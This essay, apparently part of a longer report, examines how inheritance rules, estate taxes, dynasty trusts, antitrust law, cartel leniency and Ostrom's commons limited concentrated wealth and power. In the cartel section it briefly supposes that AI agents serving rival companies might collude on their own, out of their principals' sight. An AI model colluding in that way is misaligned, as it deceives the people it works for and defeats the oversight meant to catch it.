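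The code's requirement of equal division probably still slowed the growth of some fortunes and broke up some farms, but it clearly wasn't strong enough to offset the profits of industrialisation. In 1914 wealth was even more concentrated in Britain, where a landowner could still leave nearly everything to one son, but Britain differed from France in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence of the code's effect.

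### Taxes at death

An estate tax falls on what the dead person leaves, and an inheritance tax on what each heir receives. Either comes close to a strict cap if the rate is high enough. The United States taxed inheritances to help pay for the Civil War and again for its war with Spain, and it has had a federal estate tax since the First World War. The top rate was 77% from 1941 to 1976 and is now 40%.

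Laws that divide an estate among the children are easier to enforce than taxes on the estate, because each child has a reason to check that the others don't take too much, while all of them gain if the estate is undervalued for tax.

The usual way to avoid the tax was a trust, in which a trustee manages property for other people. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach describe how this worked before 1986. A woman would leave money in trust for her daughter for life, then her granddaughter for life, then her great-grandchildren. The family might pay tax when she set up the trust, but not when the daughter or granddaughter died, because neither owned anything in the trust that she could pass on.

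In 1986 Congress imposed a separate tax on transfers that skip a generation in this way. But it let each donor put $1 million into a trust free of the tax, and it set no time limit on the exemption. Congress relied on the states' perpetuities rules to end these trusts eventually.

Instead, the states began to repeal the rules. Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin had done so before 1986 for other reasons, with little effect on their trust business. Delaware followed in 1995 and openly said it wanted to compete with them. By the end of 2004, twenty states allowed trusts to last forever or nearly so. Utah and Wyoming set limits of a thousand years. Lawyers call these dynasty trusts.

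The potential savings are large. One estate planner calculated that $1 million growing at 5% a year would become about $131.5 million after a century in a tax-free trust, but only about $10.4 million if the family paid a 47% tax every 25 years. The calculation requires the family to spend none of the money for a hundred years, and Sitkoff and Schanzenbach are sceptical of its assumptions.

They also compared states before and after repeal, and estimated that a state gained about $6 billion in trust assets on average, an increase of 20%. Across the seventeen states that had repealed the rule by 2003, that comes to roughly $100 billion, or about a tenth of the trust assets institutions reported to federal banking authorities. The estimate is imprecise and excludes trusts run by private individuals.

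Only states that did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere gained business, so the states earned no direct tax revenue from repeal. Local banks and trust companies, which had lobbied for repeal, earned the fees. The federal government bore the cost but had no vote in the state legislatures.

Most states now allow very long trusts. Minnesota raised its limit from 90 years to 500 in 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Updates to Minnesota Trust Law*. Horowitz and Sitkoff argue in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* that a perpetual trust is effectively an entail, and that states whose constitutions ban perpetuities therefore may not recognise one. Cronan also compares dynasty trusts to entails in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (2023), and thinks the old ways of breaking entails could guide reform.

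The exemption has also grown, reaching $15 million per person, or $30 million for a married couple, in 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *IRS Announces Increased Gift and Estate Tax Exemption Amounts for 2026* (2025). Newsroom America's *IRS Releases 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (2026) reports that it rises to $15.48 million for people who die in 2027. Only about one American death in a thousand now leads to a federal estate tax bill. Estate and gift taxes have recently raised around $30 billion a year, less than 1% of federal revenue.

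Nobody has a good figure for total estate tax avoidance. The economist Wojciech Kopczuk studied American estate tax returns from the 1970s and found that people who had been ill for months or years before they died reported estates 15 to 20% smaller than similar people who died suddenly. Medical bills and lost income did not seem to explain the difference, which suggests that many rich people put off tax planning until they fell ill. The difference reflects only this late planning, so total avoidance was probably larger.

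### War and peaceful limits

Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017) argues that the big reductions in inequality came from mass-mobilisation wars, violent revolutions, state collapse and deadly epidemics. In Japan, for example, the richest 1%'s share of income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. Scheidel thinks that most peaceful reforms had small effects, and that those with large effects, including the East Asian land ceilings, usually had violence or the threat of it behind them.

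The French records support him on the main point. Wealth became more concentrated during a century in which the law required estates to be divided, and Piketty and colleagues attribute the steep fall after 1914 to "adverse shocks" rather than to a natural stage of economic growth.

Piketty's later work gives more credit to the law. The wars and the Depression destroyed many fortunes, but in his view high taxes on income and estates then kept people from rebuilding them. The share of wealth held by the richest French people kept falling for decades after 1945, which is hard to explain by wartime destruction alone. Scheidel can reply that governments only managed to impose such taxes because of the wars, and the history of the American estate tax fits this quite well. Even if the wars made the taxes possible, it would still be the taxes that kept people from rebuilding their fortunes.

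The economist Daniel Waldenström argues instead that wealth became more equal mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions, rather than because of war or heavy taxation.

Scheidel looks mainly for periods when inequality fell, so his approach can also easily miss a rule that stops it from rising. Peaceful inheritance rules have a poor record of breaking up existing great fortunes. The case that they can slow the growth of new ones is stronger, though it depends on guesses about what would have happened without the rules.

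### Votes in Switzerland and California

Two Swiss votes suggest that new limits are hard to pass in peacetime even when they would affect very few people. On 30 November 2025, Swiss voters considered a 50% federal tax on estates and gifts, with the first 50 million francs exempt. At the time, only cantons and communes levied such taxes, according to the Swiss government's *Initiative for a Future*. SwissCommunity's *Two initiatives, two resounding defeats* reports that 78.3% of voters and every canton rejected the proposal. In 2015, 71% had rejected a 20% tax on estates above 2 million francs, according to Baker McKenzie's *Swiss voters reject federal inheritance tax initiative* (2025). The 2025 proposal won less support even though its threshold was 25 times higher, but it also had a much higher rate and reserved the revenue for climate policy, so comparing the votes doesn't isolate the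 effect of the threshold.

Unlike an inheritance tax, California's Proposition 40 would have taxed people while they were alive, through a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The Washington Times (2026) reported that it would also have covered trusts of that size. The health workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion. Voters rejected it in November 2026 by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*).

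Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) describes it as a countermeasure that billionaires put on the ballot. Only another public vote can undo it, so the attempt to impose a cap left the state less able to impose one.

Money probably mattered, since opponents of the tax outspent its supporters by about ten to one, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). But the Democratic governor also opposed it, and critics warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax payments. In the same election, Californians voted to extend a higher tax on large incomes indefinitely, so they weren't against taxing the rich in general.

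### Holders that never die

An inheritance limit can still apply to a company that outlives its founder by centuries, because people own its shares, and the shares count as part of their estates when they die. The limit is harder to apply to a dynasty trust because no beneficiary owns the fund. A foundation may have no owners at all. In both cases the wealth can grow from one generation to the next without anyone's death triggering a tax or a division.

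Some governments therefore tax trusts and foundations on a fixed schedule instead of at a death. Britain charges many trusts up to 6% of their value above an allowance every ten years. At the full rate, three charges take about 17% over thirty years, compared with the 40% that British inheritance tax can take at a single death. Germany taxes a family foundation every thirty years, roughly as if a parent had left its assets to two children.

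A legislature could set a date like this for any holder without a natural lifespan, including an AI agent, but it would lose some of the advantages of taxing at death. The foundation's managers are still there on the day of the tax, and they have had thirty years' notice and have every reason to argue for a low valuation. The two children are hypothetical, so there are no heirs who might check the managers' figures.

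## Antitrust law and limits on the size and combination of firms

A company can outlive its founders, as a foundation can, and it can also grow by buying its rivals. Many Americans became alarmed in the 1880s, when a few "trusts" came to control industries such as oil and sugar. The owners of competing companies handed their shares to one board of trustees, which ran the companies together. Senator John Sherman compared such power to a king's. Americans still call their competition laws antitrust laws, after these trusts.

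### What the law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, such as a deal between competitors to fix a price. It also forbids monopolising a market or trying to. The Clayton Act of 1914 added that no company may buy another if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. Anyone who suffers a loss because of a violation can sue for three times the amount, so customers and rivals have a strong reason to help enforce the law.

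Antitrust law sets no maximum size for a firm. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up US Steel, which made about half the country's steel, because the law "does not make mere size an offence". A firm can legally win 90% of a market with a better product, but it may break the law if it keeps that share by paying shops not to stock a competitor's product. The government therefore has to prove how a firm gained or kept its power, which is much harder than measuring land to enforce a limit on acreage.

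The law also has to decide what counts as one firm, because agreeing on prices is a crime between competitors but legal between departments of the same company. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns can't conspire with each other, because they have the same interests.

A ban on price-fixing gives firms a reason to merge, which is the opposite of the splitting that a ceiling on land encourages. American courts began to enforce the ban seriously in the late 1890s. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux counted more than 1,800 American firms that disappeared into larger ones between 1895 and 1904. The law was only one cause of these mergers, since many of the firms had also just been through a depression and ruinous price wars.

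### Three attempts to break up a company

By 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil. It obtained secret discounts from railways, bought competitors and undercut those who refused to sell. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the group's Ohio company to leave the Standard Oil trust. The owners kept control by other means, and in 1899 they put the whole group under a holding company in New Jersey, where the law let one company own shares in others.

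The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the group into 34 companies. But the holding company's shareholders received shares in all of them, so Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the group, now owned about a quarter of each company. The new companies mostly kept to their old territories at first, and as their share prices rose, Rockefeller became richer than ever. They competed more as ownership spread over the following decades. The break-up was only partly responsible for the increased competition, since new oilfields had already cut Standard's share of refining to about two thirds by 1911. Two of the largest companies, Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

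The division of AT&T had a clearer effect. AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies and the main long-distance network. Long-distance rivals needed its local lines to reach customers, and AT&T had a strong incentive to give them poor connections. The government sued in 1974, AT&T agreed to a settlement in 1982, and its local companies became seven independent regional firms on 1 January 1984.

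A local company with no long-distance business had much less reason to favour AT&T. By the mid-1990s AT&T's share of long-distance revenue had fallen from about 90% to about half. Prices fell too, though partly because regulators changed the fees that long-distance companies paid for local connections. Local service mostly remained a monopoly. The regional firms began to merge after Congress rewrote telephone law in 1996. By the end of 2006 one of them had bought three others and AT&T, and had taken AT&T's name.

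Microsoft escaped a break-up. The government sued in 1998, arguing that Microsoft had protected its Windows monopoly by keeping a rival web browser, Netscape, off new computers. In June 2000 a judge ordered the company to split into one business for Windows and another for its other software. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but reversed the order. The judge had refused to hold a proper hearing on the remedy and had secretly given interviews about the case while it was under way.

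A new administration dropped the demand for a break-up, and a court approved most of a settlement in 2002. Microsoft had to let computer makers promote rival software and give other developers the technical information they needed to work with Windows. Court supervision lasted until 2011. Windows stayed dominant on personal computers, but Microsoft's browser lost its lead to newer ones, including Google's. Some observers think the case made Microsoft too cautious to crush Google when it was young. That is plausible, but nobody can know what Microsoft would have done otherwise.

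### From power to prices and partly back

In the 1960s courts stopped mergers that would hardly attract attention today. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had 7.5% of the city's grocery sales. Robert Bork, a law professor, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that such decisions protected inefficient firms and harmed shoppers. He wanted judges to consider only "consumer welfare", and the Supreme Court adopted the phrase in 1979.

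Judges and officials came to ask whether a merger or business practice would raise prices or reduce output or quality. This gave them something to measure and made the law more predictable. But a firm's political influence or power over suppliers no longer mattered much unless customers were harmed. The test is also awkward to apply to a search engine or social network that is free to use.

Lina Khan revived the older concern in a 2017 article she wrote as a law student. She argued that Amazon could keep prices low and still gain dangerous power over the businesses that depended on it. From 2021 to 2025 she led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Supporters of this approach are called neo-Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who saw very large companies as a threat to democracy.

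Both sides dispute the economic evidence. In a much-cited study, Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that American firms' prices rose from 21% above the cost of producing one more unit in 1980 to 61% above it in 2016. Other economists get much smaller increases with different measures of cost. Even a real increase might partly reflect the growth of efficient firms rather than weak enforcement.

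### Google, Meta and the European alternative

Three recent American cases tested whether courts would again break up a dominant company.

| Case | Government sued | Main result | Break-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Supreme Court ruling, May 1911 | Yes |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Company divided, January 1984 | Yes, by settlement |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Settlement approved, November 2002 | Ordered in 2000, reversed in 2001 |
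| Google search | October 2020 | Remedies ruling, September 2025 | No; both sides appealed |
| Meta | December 2020 | Government lost, November 2025 | No; government appealed |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | Remedies ruling, September 2026 | No |

In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies to make it their default search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026).

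Mehta set out the remedies in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). For six years, Google can't make exclusive deals for its search engine, Chrome browser or AI assistants, and it must share some of its search data with qualified competitors. It does not have to sell Chrome, because it had not used Chrome to impose the illegal deals. It can also keep paying companies for default placement, because Mehta thought a ban could cripple some of those companies. He found a proposed rule against circumventing the judgment too vague and rejected it.

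AI affected the outcome. No witness at the original trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta wrote that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which he did not consider a judge's strength.

The advertising case concerned software that websites use to sell ad space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use its tool for managing this space if they wanted full access to its ad exchange. In September 2026 she refused to make Google sell either product. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her view that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed". Digiday reported that she doubted whether a credible buyer existed, and that appeals could have delayed a sale for years while the market changed.

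Google must instead make its products work with rival ones, share data and stop favouring itself in bidding. The Department of Justice (2026) called this a significant victory, but it had earlier warned the judge that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways that were too hard to detect (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). Checking that Google treats its rivals fairly is harder for a court than checking that a company has sold a subsidiary, because someone has to keep examining an exchange that handles 55 million requests a second.

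Vaheesan, whose organisation supported the government in both cases, argues that the judges let Google keep the means it had used to break the law. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, welcomed the search ruling as a major defeat for those who want to break up large technology companies. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 45% in the year after that ruling. Much of the rise probably reflected enthusiasm about AI, so it is a poor measure of how weak the remedies were.

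The FTC's case against Meta failed at an earlier stage. The agency wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which it had not tried to stop at the time. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, and that the agency had not done so. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube, but Boasberg thought they belonged in it.

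By then people used Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos from strangers. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts made up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC had asked for a remedy six years after the WhatsApp purchase, and the trial came more than four years later. When a case depends on a firm's market share, the market can change before a long case is decided.

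Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. Appeals could change that. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported in October that the agency was seeking to revive its lawsuit. In the search case, Google wants the appeals court to throw out the verdict, while state governments want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Without a ban, they argue, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing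 as early as 9 December 2026.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act avoids some of these problems by imposing duties on large platforms without waiting for proof of a monopoly. A company normally falls under the law if it has:

- yearly EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion;
- a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

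Such a company can't rank its own products above similar ones from rivals, for example, and it has to tell the European Commission about planned purchases of other digital companies. The law does not limit how large a company can become, but it forbids companies to split up their services to stay below the thresholds. This prevents the kind of trick Licinius Stolo tried with his son's land. The Commission can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide sales. Its first fines under this law, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, which were small for companies of their size.

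### How cartels come to light

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Its members have good reason to hide the agreement, and customers may never notice that they are paying too much, so the authorities try to turn the members against one another.

Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess and cooperate escapes punishment, while the others face the full penalty. The United States started one in 1978 but received only about one application a year. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for a firm that confessed before any investigation began, and extended that immunity to the firm's cooperating employees. Applications soon rose to about one a month. In one of the best-known cases, the French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to a worldwide vitamin cartel and paid no criminal fine in the United States. Its Swiss partner, Hoffmann-La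 Roche, paid $500 million.

Leniency changes the deterrence condition, because a cartel member now has to worry about its partners as well as the authorities. Here *G* is the profit the member still expects from the cartel, with *p* (detection) and *F* (the fine) as before. Let *q* be the chance that another member confesses first, which would end the profits and bring the fine. Staying silent is then worth

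(1 − *q*)(*G* − *pF*) − *qF*.

Confessing first is worth zero, since the firm gives up its future profit but pays no fine. Suppose *G* is 30, *F* is 100 and *p* is 10%. Silence is worth 20 units if *q* is zero, but its value turns negative once *q* exceeds one in six, and the firm should then confess. With one partner who has a 4% chance of confessing, the firm stays silent. With five such partners, each deciding independently, the chance that at least one confesses is about 18%, so the firm should try to confess first. A firm that confesses may still have to compensate its customers, which makes silence more attractive than in this example.

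Leniency programmes for cartels that confess are hard to evaluate because nobody knows how many cartels remain hidden. The economist Nathan Miller studied the timing of American cartel cases between 1985 and 2005. He reasoned that a better programme should first bring more cases, as existing cartels confessed, and then fewer, as firms stopped forming new ones. He found this pattern after 1993, and estimated that cartels became about 60% more likely to be detected and that about 60% fewer formed. These estimates depend on his model, and something else may have reduced the number of later cases.

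Laboratory experiments let researchers observe every cartel. Maria Bigoni and colleagues had people set prices in a simulated market where they could discuss prices illegally. Fewer of them formed cartels under leniency, but the cartels that did form were more stable. When people could earn a reward for reporting a cartel, prices fell to the competitive level.

Some governments pay individual whistleblowers for the same reason. Since 2025 the US Justice Department has offered them up to 30% of the criminal fine in some large cases. An employee can expose a cartel even when all the companies in it trust one another. In the 1990s Mark Whitacre, an executive at the food company Archer Daniels Midland, worked with the FBI to secretly record meetings of a cartel in lysine, an ingredient in animal feed. His company paid a $100 million fine.

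Prices can also reveal a cartel. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. When newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several large stocks suddenly began to use odd eighths. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit. Such a pattern can justify an investigation but doesn't prove an agreement, since competitors may reach similar prices by watching one another.

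Leniency applications worldwide fell by more than half between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD. Firms may be forming fewer cartels, or they may be less willing to confess because compensating customers has become more expensive.

Leniency works only if a cartel member can benefit from exposing the others. If one person owned all six firms in the example, the owner would gain nothing from one firm's confession, because the other five would be fined. The same would be true of copies of an AI agent that all worked for one principal. Agents working for rival companies would have separate interests that leniency could exploit, but if they colluded on their own, their principals might not know there was anything to confess.

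### Buying a company without buying it

Merger rules depend on recognising a merger, and companies have long looked for deals that don't count as one. The Clayton Act originally covered only purchases of shares, so a firm could buy a rival's factories instead. Congress didn't close this gap until 1950. Since the late 1970s companies have also had to report large mergers in advance and wait, usually for 30 days, because stopping a merger is much easier than undoing one.

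AI companies have found a newer way round the rules. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the start-up Inflection and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection continued as a company with a new business. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal was a merger in substance, because Microsoft had acquired the team and its know-how, but cleared it because Inflection had not been a strong competitor.

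Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, made a much bigger deal of this kind in December 2025. It licensed technology from Groq, a start-up with a competing chip design, and hired Groq's founder, its president and other employees. Journalists reported that the deal was worth about $20 billion. The licence was non-exclusive, and Groq stayed in business under a new chief executive. Under American law, companies generally don't have to report a non-exclusive licence and a set of job offers as a merger, although the authorities can still investigate them.

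A large company may have good reasons for these deals besides evasion, such as wanting the engineers but not the rest of the business. But the advance notice that makes merger control effective depends on the legal form of the deal, which the companies choose. The British authority could examine the deal despite its form because British law covers transfers of people and know-how, and because the authority found out about the deal.

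### When restraint may be illegal

The foragers Boehm described acted together to limit one another. Competing companies that tried the same could face a lawsuit, because almost any agreement among competitors to do less is suspect under antitrust law.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They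 accept that any of the companies may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Executives can praise the same idea in public without agreeing to act on it, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to lobby together for laws that would restrict competition. A binding deal on how fast to train new models would carry much more legal risk.

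An agreement among AI companies to slow development might violate antitrust law even if it were well intentioned. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger. The law also covers agreements about things other than price. In 1969 the government sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled by promising to stop. Their agreement delayed a technology that protected the public, which an AI slowdown would be meant to do, but both involve rivals agreeing to develop something more slowly.

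Amodei had seen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover some conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. Each company is still free to slow down alone, but in July senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure" against doing so.

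## Which conditions made human limits hold

A company that wants its whole industry to slow down, but would lose too much by doing so alone, has a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest don't automatically act on it. If one villager reports an oversized estate, all the others benefit too, so each would rather leave the reporting to someone else.

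The problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose that stopping a land-grabber is worth 50 units to a village, shared equally, and whoever does it loses 4 units. In a village of ten, each person gains 5 units, so it's worth doing even for someone acting alone. In a village of a thousand, each person gains 0.05 units, so nobody will do it, although the village would gain 46 units overall. Olson concluded that large groups usually act only under compulsion, or when those who take part get something that the others don't. English lords had such an incentive, because they could keep land they seized from monasteries.

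Olson's argument also helps explain how caps disappear. The American trust companies that lobbied to end time limits on trusts stood to earn large fees, while the lost tax revenue cost each taxpayer very little.

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) applied similar reasoning to a shared pasture. Say ten herders use it, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 units but does 12 units of damage to the grazing. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, 1.2 units, and so gains 8.8 units by adding the cow. But if all ten herders add a cow, each ends up 2 units worse off.

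Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail because people who held back would lose out to those who didn't. He recommended either private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as laws against robbing banks. This leaves Olson's problem unsolved, because someone has to do the coercing and everyone else benefits from that work too.

### Villages that policed themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied people who had solved this problem without dividing the resource or relying on the state to police it. Her cases included mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation canals in Spain and the Philippines. These systems ranged in age from over a hundred years to over a thousand.

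From 1517, the Swiss village of Törbel did not let anyone send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money. Cheating was also hard because the villagers counted the cows on arrival to work out each family's share of the cheese. The cap protected the grass but did not make the farmers equal, since a family with more hay could send more cows.

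In three Japanese mountain villages, rights to the common land belonged to households. A household needed the village's permission to split in two, so a large family couldn't get a bigger share by splitting. The headman announced when people could start gathering each product. In one village, every household sent a single adult to cut the winter fodder. These adults cut side by side, tied the grass into equal bundles and drew lots for them.

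Most of the villages hired "detectives", who patrolled the commons on horseback every day. A detective who caught someone gathering too early might demand some cash and sake for himself. The offender also lost the harvest and had to pay the village to get his tools and horse back. Fines rose with the seriousness of the offence, and the worst offenders risked ostracism or banishment.

A detective in the village of Hirano once found thirty people on the commons while it was closed, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. They had to give money to the village school instead of the usual fine of sake. This may have been sensible flexibility, or one detective may have been unable to demand more from thirty neighbours.

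In Castellón, an irrigated district in eastern Spain, officials imposed 441 fines for breaking such rules in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Roughly 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. If each of about 1,000 farmers had a chance to steal water every two weeks, the recorded thefts amounted to 0.8% of the opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers did not steal on about 97% of the occasions when they could have.

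This is surprising, because the fines were a few pennies at most and stolen water could occasionally save a whole season's crop. Under Becker's deterrence condition, farmers should have stolen much more. Ostrom's explanation is that most people will follow a rule that requires sacrifice as long as they can see that most others do. Monitoring catches thieves, but it also reassures people that most others are following the rule. It can also take very little effort. In nearby Valencia, a farmer waiting for his turn had to stand near the canal anyway, where he could watch the person ahead of him. Even a small fine made the offender aware that his neighbours knew, and this mattered because their grandchildren would probably be farming next to his. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* reviews other theories, including one that people cooperate because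 they see the rules as legitimate.

Ostrom found eight features that her lasting cases shared:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
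6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. In a large system, small groups run local matters within larger organisations.

She called the list speculative and did not claim that a community needed every item.

### How the principles have held up

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies. They coded 77 cases from these studies, noting where they could whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in all.

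All eleven conditions were more common in the successes than in the failures. The strongest result was for monitors who answered to the users. Of the successful communities with information on this point, 27 of 29 had such monitors, compared with 1 of 9 failures. Having monitors of any kind was a weaker sign of success, since 10 of 28 failures had them. Matching what people took to what they contributed was also strongly associated with success. Graduated penalties had more modest support, appearing in 13 of 17 successes and 7 of 19 failures. The evidence was weakest for nesting small groups within larger ones.

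These are small numbers, and many case studies didn't mention the principle in question. Cox and colleagues generally relied on what the original researchers had written, and researchers who know that a forest has survived may look harder for the reasons Ostrom proposed. The state of a resource can also affect which rules people adopt. One study of 95 Indian forests found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers hired them once they had a problem.

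*Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) recoded 69 of the cases with a stricter definition of success that also considered conflict and mistrust. Successful communities averaged 8.7 of the eleven principles, and unsuccessful ones averaged 4.3. Combinations of principles mattered much more than any single one. But only 27 of the cases had information on all eleven, and the new coding sometimes differed from the old.

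Experiments provide better evidence on monitoring. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* summarises randomised trials in six countries in which community monitoring reduced the use of shared resources. The researchers randomly chose which communities would get help to start monitoring, so problems the communities already had can't explain the result. The trials did not test the other principles in the same way.

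It's less clear whether the principles would work on a larger scale. Cox and colleagues thought several probably would, but did not test this. They also cite research linking access to towns and markets with less cooperation and more overuse. People who can earn a living elsewhere have less reason to protect a shared canal or forest.

### When the enforcers are the elite

Ostrom's farmers made rules for themselves. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argue that most states in history kept the peace through rules that powerful people made to keep others out. Each powerful family or faction received something valuable that outsiders couldn't have, such as land, a trade monopoly or a public office. Open fighting would have put that income at risk, so each had a reason to leave the others alone.

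They call this a limited access order. It restrains members of the elite to some extent and everyone else much more. In an open access order, anyone who meets the same general conditions can start a company or a political party, so competition limits how long one group can keep its advantages. They say Britain, France and the United States moved from limited to open access in the nineteenth century. They think this became possible once elites had extended the rule of law to one another, brought the armed forces under political control and created organisations that outlived their members. English kings had seen such long-lived organisations as a threat when the organisations owned land.

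The theory is hard to test because "limited access" covers almost every state before 1800 and most countries today. Still, it explains why people with the power to enforce a limit so often exempt themselves, a question Olson and Ostrom largely leave out.

### Six human institutions compared

| Institution | What it measured | Who counted as one holder | Who enforced it | Main evasion | How well it worked |
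|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions in foraging bands | Power over other adults, and meat | Each person, in practice mostly men | The rest of the band | Moving to another band | Well against lasting personal rule, less well within families |
| Land limits | Area | A household, an individual, or a father with the sons under his power | Magistrates, commissions or village committees | Using the names of relatives or invented people | Poorly in Rome for most of the time and in most of India; well in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea |
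| Monogamy | Spouses at one time | Each person | Churches and states, often after a complaint from a spouse or relative | Concubines, mistresses, and divorce followed by remarriage | Well for marriage, poorly for sexual partners |
| Sumptuary laws | Clothing and ceremonies | The wearer, with wives and children taking the man's rank | Officials, guilds and informers | New products, or paying the fine | Unevenly, until governments gave them up |
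| Inheritance rules | Property passing at death | The estate or each heir | Heirs, lords and tax offices | Trusts and gifts during life | Divided many estates but did not stop great fortunes from growing |
| Antitrust | Market power and conduct | A company and the subsidiaries it fully owns | Agencies, courts, and injured customers or rivals | Secret cartels, and deals that don't count as mergers | Exposed cartels and stopped some mergers, but rarely broke up a company |

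Land limits are the most useful to compare because similar rules worked in some countries and failed in others. Together with the other limits in the table, they suggest five conditions that make a cap easier to enforce.

1. Other people can see the holding. Everyone in a band knew who had meat, whereas Rome lost track of its own public land.
2. Holders are hard to multiply. Licinius Stolo needed a real son to get a second allowance, but some Indian landowners simply invented people. Japan prevented much of this by counting a household as one holder.
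3. The enforcers together are stronger than any single holder. A few armed hunters could kill the strongest man in camp. In Rome, a large landholder vetoed Tiberius Gracchus's bill and another led the crowd that killed him. Japan's landlords faced an occupying army, which fits Scheidel's view that large reductions in inequality have usually had violence behind them.
4. The enforcers gain from enforcing. Tenants on Japan's village committees could receive the excess land they found. The consul who took over Rome's land disputes had nothing to gain and left for a war.
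5. Leaving is costly for the holder. A farmer can't take his fields with him, but Standard Oil escaped an Ohio court order by reorganising in New Jersey.

Finally, a cap on one person often holds better when everyone else can leave easily, as foragers could when a leader became too demanding.

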